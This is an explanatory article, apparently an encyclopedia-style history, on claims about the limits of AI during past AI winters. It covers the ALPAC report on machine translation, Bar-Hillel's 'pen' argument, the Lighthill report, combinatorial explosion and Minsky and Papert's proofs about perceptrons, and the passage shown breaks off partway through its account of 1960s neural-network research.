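# Expert claims about the limits of AI: how they formed in past winters and how they turned out

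## AI winters, and the arguments made for limits

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI), and belief in it, fall sharply. The phrase dates from a 1984 conference panel, whose text McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Writers have since applied it to earlier slumps. Most of the slumps had a limit argument among their causes, meaning an argument that a method, or AI as a whole, cannot get past some level of performance. Researchers, funders and outside reviewers made such arguments about several lines of work, including machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks. Money and talent moved away, though all three technologies are now in everyday use.

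The main episodes are these:

- 1960–1966, machine translation: a US government panel, ALPAC, judged that the work had produced little of use, and American funding dried up.
- 1969, perceptrons: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on the simplest neural networks, and such networks lost their standing in computer science.
- 1973, the Lighthill report: the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had disappointed, and British support shrank for almost a decade.
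- 1971–1976, speech recognition: ARPA (later DARPA), the US defence research agency that paid for much early American AI, ended its speech programme after five years. Historians dispute whether the 1970s as a whole were a winter.
- Late 1980s, expert systems: programs that apply rules written down from interviews with human specialists sold well, then proved costly to maintain, and the market collapsed.
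- 1995–2012, neural networks again: after a revival in the 1980s, they stayed at the margin of AI until the early 2010s.
- 2018–2026, deep learning: critics argued that neural networks with many layers were close to a plateau. This time the money kept coming.

### Symbolic AI and neural networks

Two approaches have competed since the 1950s, and most limit arguments concern one or the other.

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols by programmed rules. An early example is the Logic Theorist of 1956, with which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw proved theorems from a standard work of mathematical logic. *Conjoined Twins* (2023), by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes how the program represented reasoning as a tree, in which each branch was a possible sequence of logical operations, and searched for a branch that ended in the theorem.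 It kept the tree manageable with heuristics, which are rules or estimates that let a program ignore most possibilities but don't guarantee the best answer. People can follow every step of such a program, but they also have to supply all the knowledge it requires, and tasks like understanding English turned out to require a great deal.

A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from examples. The best-known early one was psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. His Mark I machine took the image from a 400-pixel camera, passed it through a layer of 512 adjustable weights and produced eight outputs. Training strengthened some weights and weakened others until the outputs fitted the examples, so nobody had to write down what distinguishes one shape from another. But the method needed many examples and a lot of computation, and nobody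 could identify which weight held a particular piece of knowledge.

For about three decades symbolic AI had most of the prestige. Minsky, Newell, Simon and John McCarthy, who all worked in AI, were among the first ten or so winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. All four favoured symbols, although Minsky had begun with neural networks, and between them they founded the three leading American laboratories. Newell later recalled that the researchers on the other side "ended up in electrical-engineering departments". An expert who wrote about the prospects of "AI" in 1975 or 1985 therefore usually meant symbolic programs, and work on neural networks could go on elsewhere under names such as pattern recognition.

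### A field with few sponsors

A sceptical report can cut off a field's funding only if the field has few sponsors, and early AI had very few. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2023) gives three reasons. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the work. They needed large, expensive computers. Perhaps most importantly, in Haigh's view, AI produced few technologies with clear commercial potential for several decades, so it could not attract a wider range of backers.

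Funding for early AI research was concentrated. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, the founding event of AI, ran on a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. Funding grew much larger after ARPA set up an office for computing research in 1962. One ARPA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined. ARPA awarded this money without formal competitive review, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford.

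AI researchers had few other sources of funding. IBM had sent researchers to Dartmouth and seemed a likely funder, but according to the National Research Council, an internal IBM report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. The civilian National Science Foundation made few grants for computing research in those years. Britain, too, had one main source of money for university science, the Science Research Council, as McCarthy noted in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, a reply to Lighthill.

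The arrangement affected the later episodes in two ways. It rewarded large promises, because a laboratory's income depended on persuading one or two wealthy agencies that spectacular success was near. It also meant that if officials in a single office changed their minds, or the law governing that office changed, funding could fall as it would after a general loss of confidence. A cut in funding is therefore weak evidence that most researchers had accepted the argument for it.

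### Combinatorial explosion

Many of these disputes involve combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger.

A program that has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead faces b^d possible sequences, because each choice leads to *b* more. In their paper on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues (2016) put *b* at roughly 35 for chess and 250 for Go, and the length of a game at about 80 and 150 steps, counting each player's moves. Looking six steps ahead in chess means 35^6 sequences, about 1.8 billion. A machine that checks a million sequences a second would need half an hour to look six steps ahead, 26 days for eight steps, and 87 years for ten.

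Faster computers deepen a search only slightly. A machine that can check *N* sequences in the time available reaches a depth of log *N* / log *b*, where *b* is the number of choices at each step. If *b* is 35, a machine ten times faster searches log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65 of a step, deeper, however deep the search already went. A millionfold increase in speed adds fewer than four steps. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) described this effect as the explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Lighthill thought the failure to recognise the explosion's implications was the one general cause of AI's disappointments.

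The problem was already known in 1973. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a complete analysis of the game from its opening position would cover 10^120 variations. He wrote that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years. Shannon concluded that perfect play was infeasible and spent the rest of the paper on how to play well without it.

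There are two ways to do that, and both use heuristics. A program can stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, which reduces *d*. Shannon's rough formula counted nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. A program can also ignore moves that look pointless, which reduces *b*. If it considers only six plausible moves at each step instead of 35, it can look twelve steps ahead by examining about 2.2 billion sequences, nearly the same work that six steps took before. By comparison, a machine ten times faster that still considered all 35 moves would gain less than one step. However, a program that skips moves may miss the best one.

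The arithmetic rules out exhaustive search on large problems, and nobody disputed that. Treating it as a limit on AI requires a further claim, that programs will not find heuristics good enough to solve those problems without exhaustive search. The formula b^d has no bearing on that claim. McCarthy made much the same complaint about Lighthill. He wrote that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, was a device for reducing it.

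### Four kinds of limit argument

Limit arguments rest on different kinds of support, and they go wrong in different ways. It helps to keep four kinds apart.

Some arguments for limits rest on a theorem about a defined class of machines. The standard example is *Perceptrons*, in which Minsky and Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable connections can recognise only a limited range of patterns. No later experiment can overturn a valid theorem, so any mistake lies in applying its conclusion to machines outside the class. Haigh points out in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that adding layers between input and output removed these limits, but left researchers with the problem of how to train such a network.

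A much more common argument extrapolates from poor results. Lighthill wrote that the money spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach". This was a harsh but not absurd description of the early 1970s. Using it to predict the future assumes that later attempts will resemble the earlier ones in method, data and computing power. By 1996 a commercial machine was reading the handwritten digits on cheques, using a neural network that had learned from examples.

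A third kind of argument holds that AI lacks some necessary ingredient. Linguists liked to compare the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse them correctly, a program seemed to need to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, and in 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed that almost all AI language programs put a strong emphasis on knowledge. Nobody managed to write enough of that knowledge down. Yet, as Haigh recounts, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek built a speech recogniser that relied on the probability of one word following another, estimated from a very large collection of text. By 1984 it could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Perhaps machines can do the task without the background knowledge that people need. Or perhaps the word statistics captured some of that knowledge in another form, so that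 the knowledge was necessary but writing it out by hand was not. Either way, the argument gave no good reason to expect failure.

The final argument is that the work is not worth its cost, which leaves open whether it is possible. Lighthill insisted on judging automation research against what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years, and cited an automatic landing system that used classical control methods and landed aircraft more reliably than pilots did. The expert systems of the 1980s faced the same test in the market. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. A judgement of this kind can be correct when it is made, but it stops holding when computing gets cheaper or a rival method does the job with less labour.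 It is also easy to misremember later as a finding that the thing could not be done.

Real documents mix the four kinds of argument. Lighthill's report contains a mathematical argument, a list of failures, a complaint that programs succeed only when people supply detailed knowledge, and a comparison with cheaper engineering. A reader who found one of these convincing may well have given the others too much credit.

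Any of the four can also be right about a method and wrong about the field. The critics of expert systems had a good case, because the rules were expensive to maintain and the programs broke down outside their narrow subjects. That was a good reason to abandon hand-written rules in 1990, but abandoning AI altogether would have required an argument against every other method too. Haigh thinks the slump made AI more varied, because the loss of faith in the dominant approach left room for others, including probabilistic reasoning and robots that learned from contact with their surroundings.

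### What "expert consensus" could mean

In most of these episodes, some well-informed people disagreed with what accounts often call the expert consensus. Those accounts use "consensus" to mean several different things.

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored ALPAC, the panel of scientists that judged machine translation. The panel therefore answered to likely buyers and funders of the technology. Members of a panel can test their views against one another, but whoever appoints the panel chooses its members and sets the question.

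Lighthill wrote his report alone. The chairman of the Science Research Council wanted someone from outside AI, and Lighthill acknowledged that he had spent two months reading and talking to researchers and that readers should take the result as a "highly personal view". The council published it with comments from four other scientists, including Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory had the most to lose. McCarthy, at Stanford, wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but also listed several failings of AI research that he considered real.

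Surveys come closest to measuring consensus in the everyday sense, because they count many researchers' answers to the same question. The results still depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. ALPAC and Lighthill both reached their conclusions without such a survey.

The least visible form of consensus is a field's everyday practice, including which papers reviewers accept, which projects they recommend, and what textbooks leave out. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had written their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely adopted textbook, by Patrick Winston, did not mention neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook gave them two sentences, on the grounds that "none of them have met with any degree of success". A student who learned AI from these books would have had little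 reason to suspect that researchers still disagreed about neural networks. Much of the work on the other side was done in engineering schools, by people who did not call it AI.

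## Machine translation and the ALPAC report, 1960–1966

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The historian John Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the demonstration nevertheless raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Three American agencies paid for research towards that goal over the next decade.

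### "The box was in the pen"

The best-known argument against fully automatic, high-quality translation came from inside the field. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, called the goal unreasonable in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), which he wrote for the US Office of Naval Research. He then published the argument as *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). By "high quality" he meant comparable to a qualified human translator's work, and by "fully automatic" he meant that nobody corrected the output afterwards.

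Bar-Hillel's example is a passage about a boy, Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, a translator into a language with separate words for the two must choose between them. Every competent reader chooses the playpen at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

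Most researchers expected the surrounding words to settle such cases. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that anyone who could see *N* words on either side of an ambiguous word could determine its meaning if *N* was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this held only for intelligent readers. The passage doesn't give the size of a toy box, a writing pen or a playpen. Readers already know these sizes, but a machine could store the whole paragraph, or a whole book, and still lack the fact it needs to choose the right meaning. Noting which words tend to occur together wouldn't help either, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but need different senses of "pen".

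His colleagues first asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he thought this idea "utterly chimerical". A person who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of memorising them, so a machine would have to make the same inferences in the same circumstances.

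The argument is weakest here, because Bar-Hillel conceded that one could envisage a machine making such inferences and objected only that nobody had seriously proposed how. That supports his more cautious claim that full automation was out of the question "for the foreseeable future", but it is far from enough to rule out every imaginable program. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, claiming that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach" that of qualified human translators. He described this as the view of "a small but apparently growing minority". Margaret Masterman (1959), of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, had already replied to the pen example. She lowered the target to "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation, which she considered feasible, and proposed to look for features that Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common.

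Bar-Hillel also argued that early progress was misleading. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of English renderings, given all the possible meanings of its words. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, 81 renderings remain. The program has ruled out more than 99 per cent of the possibilities, so the job looks nearly finished, but the last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths. Bar-Hillel called this an example of the "80% fallacy". He admitted he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred. But if they occurred at all, anyone who promised a qualified translator's quality would need a human editor to correct the output. He wanted researchers to accept this and build partly automated systems, which he thought were already practical.

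### What the committee compared

By 1963 the agencies wanted advice, and at their request the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chairman was John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who would attack speech recognition research in 1969. The other members who served until the work was finished were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

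ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) applied a practical test. The committee thought that the agencies had paid for most of the work in the hope of cheaper or better translation, so it asked what translation they needed and what it cost. It found no shortage. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and its Joint Publications Research Service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The committee then estimated the yearly cost of supplying 50 analysts with 11 million words of Russian text in English:

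| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output corrected by people | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Uncorrected machine output | Unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |

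Uncorrected output was by far the cheapest, but it was slow to read, and ALPAC charged for the readers' time. Its formula for the saving per 1,000 words was

S = C_H − C_M − W·N·(T_M − T_H)

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each version takes to read. Per 1,000 words, human translation cost $21.60, machine translation cost $7.63, and the machine version took 0.08 of an hour longer to read. At $10 an hour for each reader, machine translation saved 13.97 − 0.80N dollars, so it lost money with 18 or more readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations. With 175 readers, the machine version would cost about $126 more than the human one. This assumes that each copy has a reader who finishes the whole text, which seems to overstate the reading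 time. For a document with one reader, machine translation is cheaper by the same formula.

The Air Force's machine translation system translated about 7,500 words an hour, but a document took 109 days on average to come back because it waited in queues for editing and production. The Joint Publications Research Service, which used human translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Editing machine output saved little labour. When ALPAC had 23 translators try it, the four fastest produced 34 per cent less than when they translated from scratch, and the four slowest produced 37 per cent more.

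Carroll tested translation quality using three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought. He mixed their sentences at random, and eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rated them for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Eighteen readers of scientific Russian ranked the translations in much the same way.

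ALPAC also printed samples of machine output on space biology. In a list of plants that included wheat, peas and beans, two of the four systems printed "onion/bow" and left the reader to choose, because one Russian word has both meanings. Any method that considered the neighbouring words should have resolved this. The programs of 1964 failed on much easier cases than Bar-Hillel's "pen" example, so their poor output was little evidence for the limit he claimed.

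### Price and possibility

The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text that was useful without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It added that nobody could guarantee against sudden success, though it thought this very unlikely. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. He agreed that machine translation served no useful purpose without editing, but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. The committee made a strong case against paying for the technology, based on the prices, delays and output of 1965, but it did not argue that fully automatic translation was impossible.

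The ALPAC report held up better as a short-range forecast than its critics' predictions did. The director of the Georgetown project told Bryce Nelson of *Science* (1967) to expect "freely usable machine translation" within four or five years. Locke (1975) still wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers could not predict meaning.

But the committee took a narrow view of demand. Hutchins faults it for considering only American scientists and agencies reading Russian, and for ignoring the needs of commerce and industry. He also objects that it compared general-purpose systems, two of them still prototypes, with the hand-picked sentences of the 1954 demonstration. Even some scientists wanted unedited machine output. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Nelson found 16 to 20 regular users. The output was no cheaper there than human translation, but it arrived much sooner, and the users were satisfied,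 "although no one is raving about the grammatical beauty".

ALPAC recommended spending on improvements to translation, including better ways to measure its quality, faster production, and glossaries and other aids for human translators. It also recommended that the agencies support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. Experiments in machine translation could continue on those terms. Before publication, the Academy's science policy committee worried that people would read the report as a reason to stop funding this research too. At its request, Pierce estimated that the research needed $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. This was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation and related work over the previous decade, about $2 million a year, though it was for a different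 purpose.

### The money before and after

ALPAC put government spending on machine translation research up to 1965 at $19.8 million. The Department of Defense paid $11.9 million of this, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Hutchins thinks American research on translation itself cost closer to $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total includes work on other subjects and probably a good deal of Air Force computer equipment.

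Funding for machine translation had begun to decline before the committee met. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in the 1959 fiscal year to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, then dropped to $680,000 the next year. Nelson wrote in 1967 that for four or five years sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their funds. According to Hutchins, projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown, whose system ALPAC criticised, received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964.

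Some machine translation research continued after 1966. Wayne State University's project ran until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and the Texas group revived in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. In 1971 Texas even ran a feasibility study on fully automatic high-quality translation, to which Bar-Hillel contributed *Some reflections on the present outlook for high-quality machine translation* (1971). Research also continued in Europe and Japan. According to Hutchins, substantial American government support did disappear for some twenty years. The common account that American funding dried up after the report, which Thomas Haigh repeats in Communications of the ACM, is therefore roughly right about government money. But it is wrong about the field as a whole, and it treats the report as the only cause of a retreat that was already under way.

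The cut did not extend to AI in general. In 1965, according to the National Research Council, ARPA increased Stanford's allocation enough to launch five major team projects in AI. But machine translation lost its reputation as well as its grants. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in it was "something to keep quiet about", because outsiders took the report to mean the technology was hopeless. Lighthill cited ALPAC in his 1973 account of AI's disappointments.

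### Translation learned from text

Machine translation recovered through statistical methods, which Bar-Hillel had discouraged. In his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he criticized what he called the overestimation of statistics. Around 1990 researchers at IBM, among them Jelinek and others from the speech project, built a translation program that relied only on statistics, with no hand-written grammar rules. It used the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament to estimate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. In 2016 Google introduced a neural network that learned to translate whole sentences from examples. General-purpose language models followed, and Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their findings from that year's Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) "The LLM Era is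 Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

WMT runs the field's main annual comparison, and its methods differ considerably from Carroll's. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which covered 30 language pairs. Professional annotators marked the errors in translations of whole documents, whereas Carroll's students had rated single sentences. The organisers also chose harder texts than before. There was reason to do so, since WMT (2025) noted in its call for specialised tests that evaluation on general texts "sometimes fails to discriminate machine output from human translations".

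*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language model that ranks translations, both machine and human, by comparing them with the original text. Human translations made from scratch, which were entered in seven language pairs, placed between 8th and 20th, with a mean rank of 13.3, behind strong general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5. Machine translations edited by people were entered in six pairs and came first or second in every one, with a mean rank of 1.3. The model may have ranked polished writing higher, with the translations from scratch being closer to first drafts. Or it may have ranked translations higher when their wording was close to the original, and lower when they made the freer choices that human translators make. The paper notes that only human judgements can separate these explanations, so the ranking is weak evidence that machines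 now translate better than people. It is better evidence that editing machine output, which ALPAC found slow and uneconomical, can now produce very good translations. For 2026, WMT planned to use edited or automatically selected machine output as its reference translations.

WMT (2025) described the quality of machine translation as nearly human for general texts in the major languages, but "far from being solved" in science, finance and law, where a translator must use the correct term consistently. Errors are also harder to notice than in 1964, when systems produced visibly broken English. A modern mistake may be fluent and surrounded by correct sentences. Bar-Hillel had worried about this in 1960. He wrote that a chemistry glossary would nearly always choose the right word, but in the exceptional case it would give a "meaningful but wrong translation" that an editor had no chance to catch.

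Bar-Hillel's premise that translation requires knowledge of the world has held up. *CRoW* (2023), a set of tests of common sense, includes translation among its tasks, and its annotators could identify the everyday fact that a wrong translation violated. Researchers also named a test of common sense in neural translation after his sentence about the pen. He was right that the relevant fact is often missing from the text being translated, however many neighbouring words (Weaver's *N*) a program examines. But he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write the encyclopedia. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of other text, including mentions of boxes in playpens and ink in pens, and learns enough from it to choose the right word. His "not in the foreseeable future" was correct as a forecast for the next thirty years, but "no imaginable program" was wrong, because in 1960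 he could imagine only programs whose knowledge people had entered by hand.

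## Perceptrons and the first rejection of neural networks, 1958–1988

While Bar-Hillel was arguing that nobody could write enough knowledge into a machine, Frank Rosenblatt was building one that learned from examples. His perceptron drew wide attention in 1958, but by 1970 it had few defenders left. Most of the researchers had left the field before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both of MIT, published *Perceptrons* (1969). The decline is usually explained by saying that the book proved such networks could not work, but its theorems, though important, covered only networks with one layer of adjustable connections. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran (1991), reports interviews with many of the researchers, whose accounts suggest that failed experiments and a shortage of money did more damage than the theorems.

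### The perceptron and its publicity

Rosenblatt's Mark I filled a room at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. Fixed wires connected its light sensors at random to "association units", each of which fired if it received a strong enough signal. The association units connected to response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only this second set of connections could change. Small motors adjusted their weights by turning potentiometers.

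A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. To train it, someone shows the machine an image and compares its response with the correct one. If the response is right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, the weights from all the active association units go up by a small fixed amount. If it fired when it should have stayed silent, they go down by the same amount. In symbols, the change in weight *i* is

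Δw_i = η(d − o)v_i

Here v_i is 1 if association unit *i* is active and 0 if not, o is the actual response and d the desired response (both 0 or 1), and η is the size of the adjustment.

Rosenblatt claimed that if any setting of the weights gives the right answer for every training image, this rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem, and he later expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for having guessed it. The theorem does not guarantee that a suitable setting exists, or that the machine will find one quickly.

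The Office of Naval Research, which was paying for the work, publicised the perceptron before the machine was finished. At a press event in Washington in July 1958, it demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. The program classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of its field of view, and got 97 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Times also reported that Rosenblatt said later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

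The experiment was a poor basis for such hopes. A perceptron treated two images as similar if they covered many of the same sensors, whatever their shapes. It could therefore tell left from right, but it could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if the experimenters had scattered them over both sides. Rosenblatt admitted this in print, and in 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons. He complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had written in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's grant, told Olazaran that his office had welcomed the coverage because a government agency needs public support.

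### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

The simplest task that defeats a single layer is exclusive-or, which means answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit receives two inputs through the weights w1 and w2, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, it must meet four requirements:

- Neither input on, so the unit must stay silent: t ≥ 0
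- Only the first on, so it must fire: w1 > t
- Only the second on, so it must fire: w2 > t
- Both on, so it must stay silent: w1 + w2 ≤ t

Adding the second and third requirements gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w1 + w2 > t. This contradicts the fourth requirement. No weights can satisfy all four requirements, so training cannot find any.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output, now called a hidden unit, solves the problem. It receives each input with a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly with a weight of 1, and its threshold is 0.5.

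| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | silent | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | silent | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | silent | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | fires | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

Researchers knew all this well before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a 1961 review of the field and added that networks with several layers could compute any logical function. Training them was difficult because Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's response with the correct response, and the examples don't give a correct response for a hidden unit. In the network above, the designer decides what the hidden unit should detect, but in a network that learns from examples, the training has to determine this.

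### What Minsky and Papert proved

The Mark I could have computed the exclusive-or of two sensors if a suitable association unit happened to connect to both, because that unit would have served as the hidden unit. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert therefore asked more generally how much of the image a single association unit must cover. Popular accounts often reduce the book to the exclusive-or problem.

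Minsky and Papert let the designer choose any association units that each depended on only a small part of the image. Without this restriction the question would be trivial, since one unit covering the whole image could do the entire task. They defined the "order" of a perceptron as the largest number of image points that feed any one association unit. A task suits perceptrons if the order it requires stays the same as the image gets larger.

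Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its units covers every point in the image. Parity is the task of saying whether the number of active points is odd, and with two points it is the same as exclusive-or. Suppose a perceptron computes the parity of *n* points using units that each cover at most *k* of them. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so rearranging the points never changes the right answer. One can therefore average the perceptron's weights over all rearrangements, and it will still answer correctly. After averaging, the total that reaches the response unit depends only on *m*, the number of active points, and it is a polynomial in *m* of degree *k* or less. (For instance, *m* active points contain m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which has degree 2.) This total must be above the threshold when *m* is odd and not above it when *m*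 is even, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a given level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. The Mark I had 400 sensors, so computing parity over all of them would require an association unit with 400 connections, and the machine allowed at most 40.

Connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, needs less than the whole image, but the order still grows without limit as the image does. On an image of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to cover many hundreds of points each. The argument is easiest to follow when each unit covers only a small patch. A suitable figure has three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. If both strokes go to the top line, the bottom line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. Moving only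 the left stroke down connects the whole figure, and so does moving only the right one. Each move must therefore raise the perceptron's total from a level that means "not connected" to one that means "connected". Because no patch is large enough to reach both ends, moving both strokes raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron again outputs "connected". This is wrong, because the top line is now separate. The contradiction is the same as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

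Both tasks are easy for an ordinary computer program. To test connectedness, it can start at any black point, mark that point and its black neighbours, then mark their black neighbours, and so on until none are left. If any black point is still unmarked, the figure has more than one piece. Minsky and Papert pointed out that such programs need very little memory, which made the perceptron look worse compared with the rival approach.

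Minsky and Papert did not prove anything comparable about training networks with several adjustable layers, a subject *Perceptrons* covers in only a few sentences. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over, and they reported "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this judgement, and allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem. Olazaran reads these qualifications as insurance against later discoveries, but they also accurately stated what Minsky and Papert knew. Years of failed attempts made their pessimism reasonable in 1969, but it was a forecast, which readers treated as proven when they took the book as a proof against neural networks in general.

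### The replies of Block and Widrow

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* in 1970. He wrote that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Perceptron researchers had studied the simplest network first because they could analyse it, but they were more interested in networks with several layers and with feedback.

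Block also questioned the choice of tasks. People cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block said it was virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so he was not troubled if a machine failed at tasks that people also fail.

This answer is convincing on parity, which has little to do with everyday vision, but less so on connectedness. People struggle with tangled spirals, but they easily separate an ordinary object from its background, which perceptrons could not do. Rosenblatt had listed that problem in 1962 among the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had reported similar trouble with overlapping figures in 1966.

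Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University who led another of the main projects, told Olazaran that the book's results were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was already working on much more complicated networks. He was right that the theorems did not cover those networks, but he also said that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training them. His experience supported Minsky and Papert's guess about multilayer networks.

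### How the field emptied

Three American groups did most of the early work, and two of them had given up by about 1966.

Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published their own learning rule in 1960. It made larger corrections for larger errors, whereas Rosenblatt's corrections were always the same size. They used it to train networks with one adjustable layer, including a machine with 1,000 weights, but found no general way to train networks with two. Widrow's group also used the rule to build antennas that adjusted themselves to filter out a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to clean up signals on telephone lines. Widrow suggested that these successes drew him toward such applications and away from neural networks.

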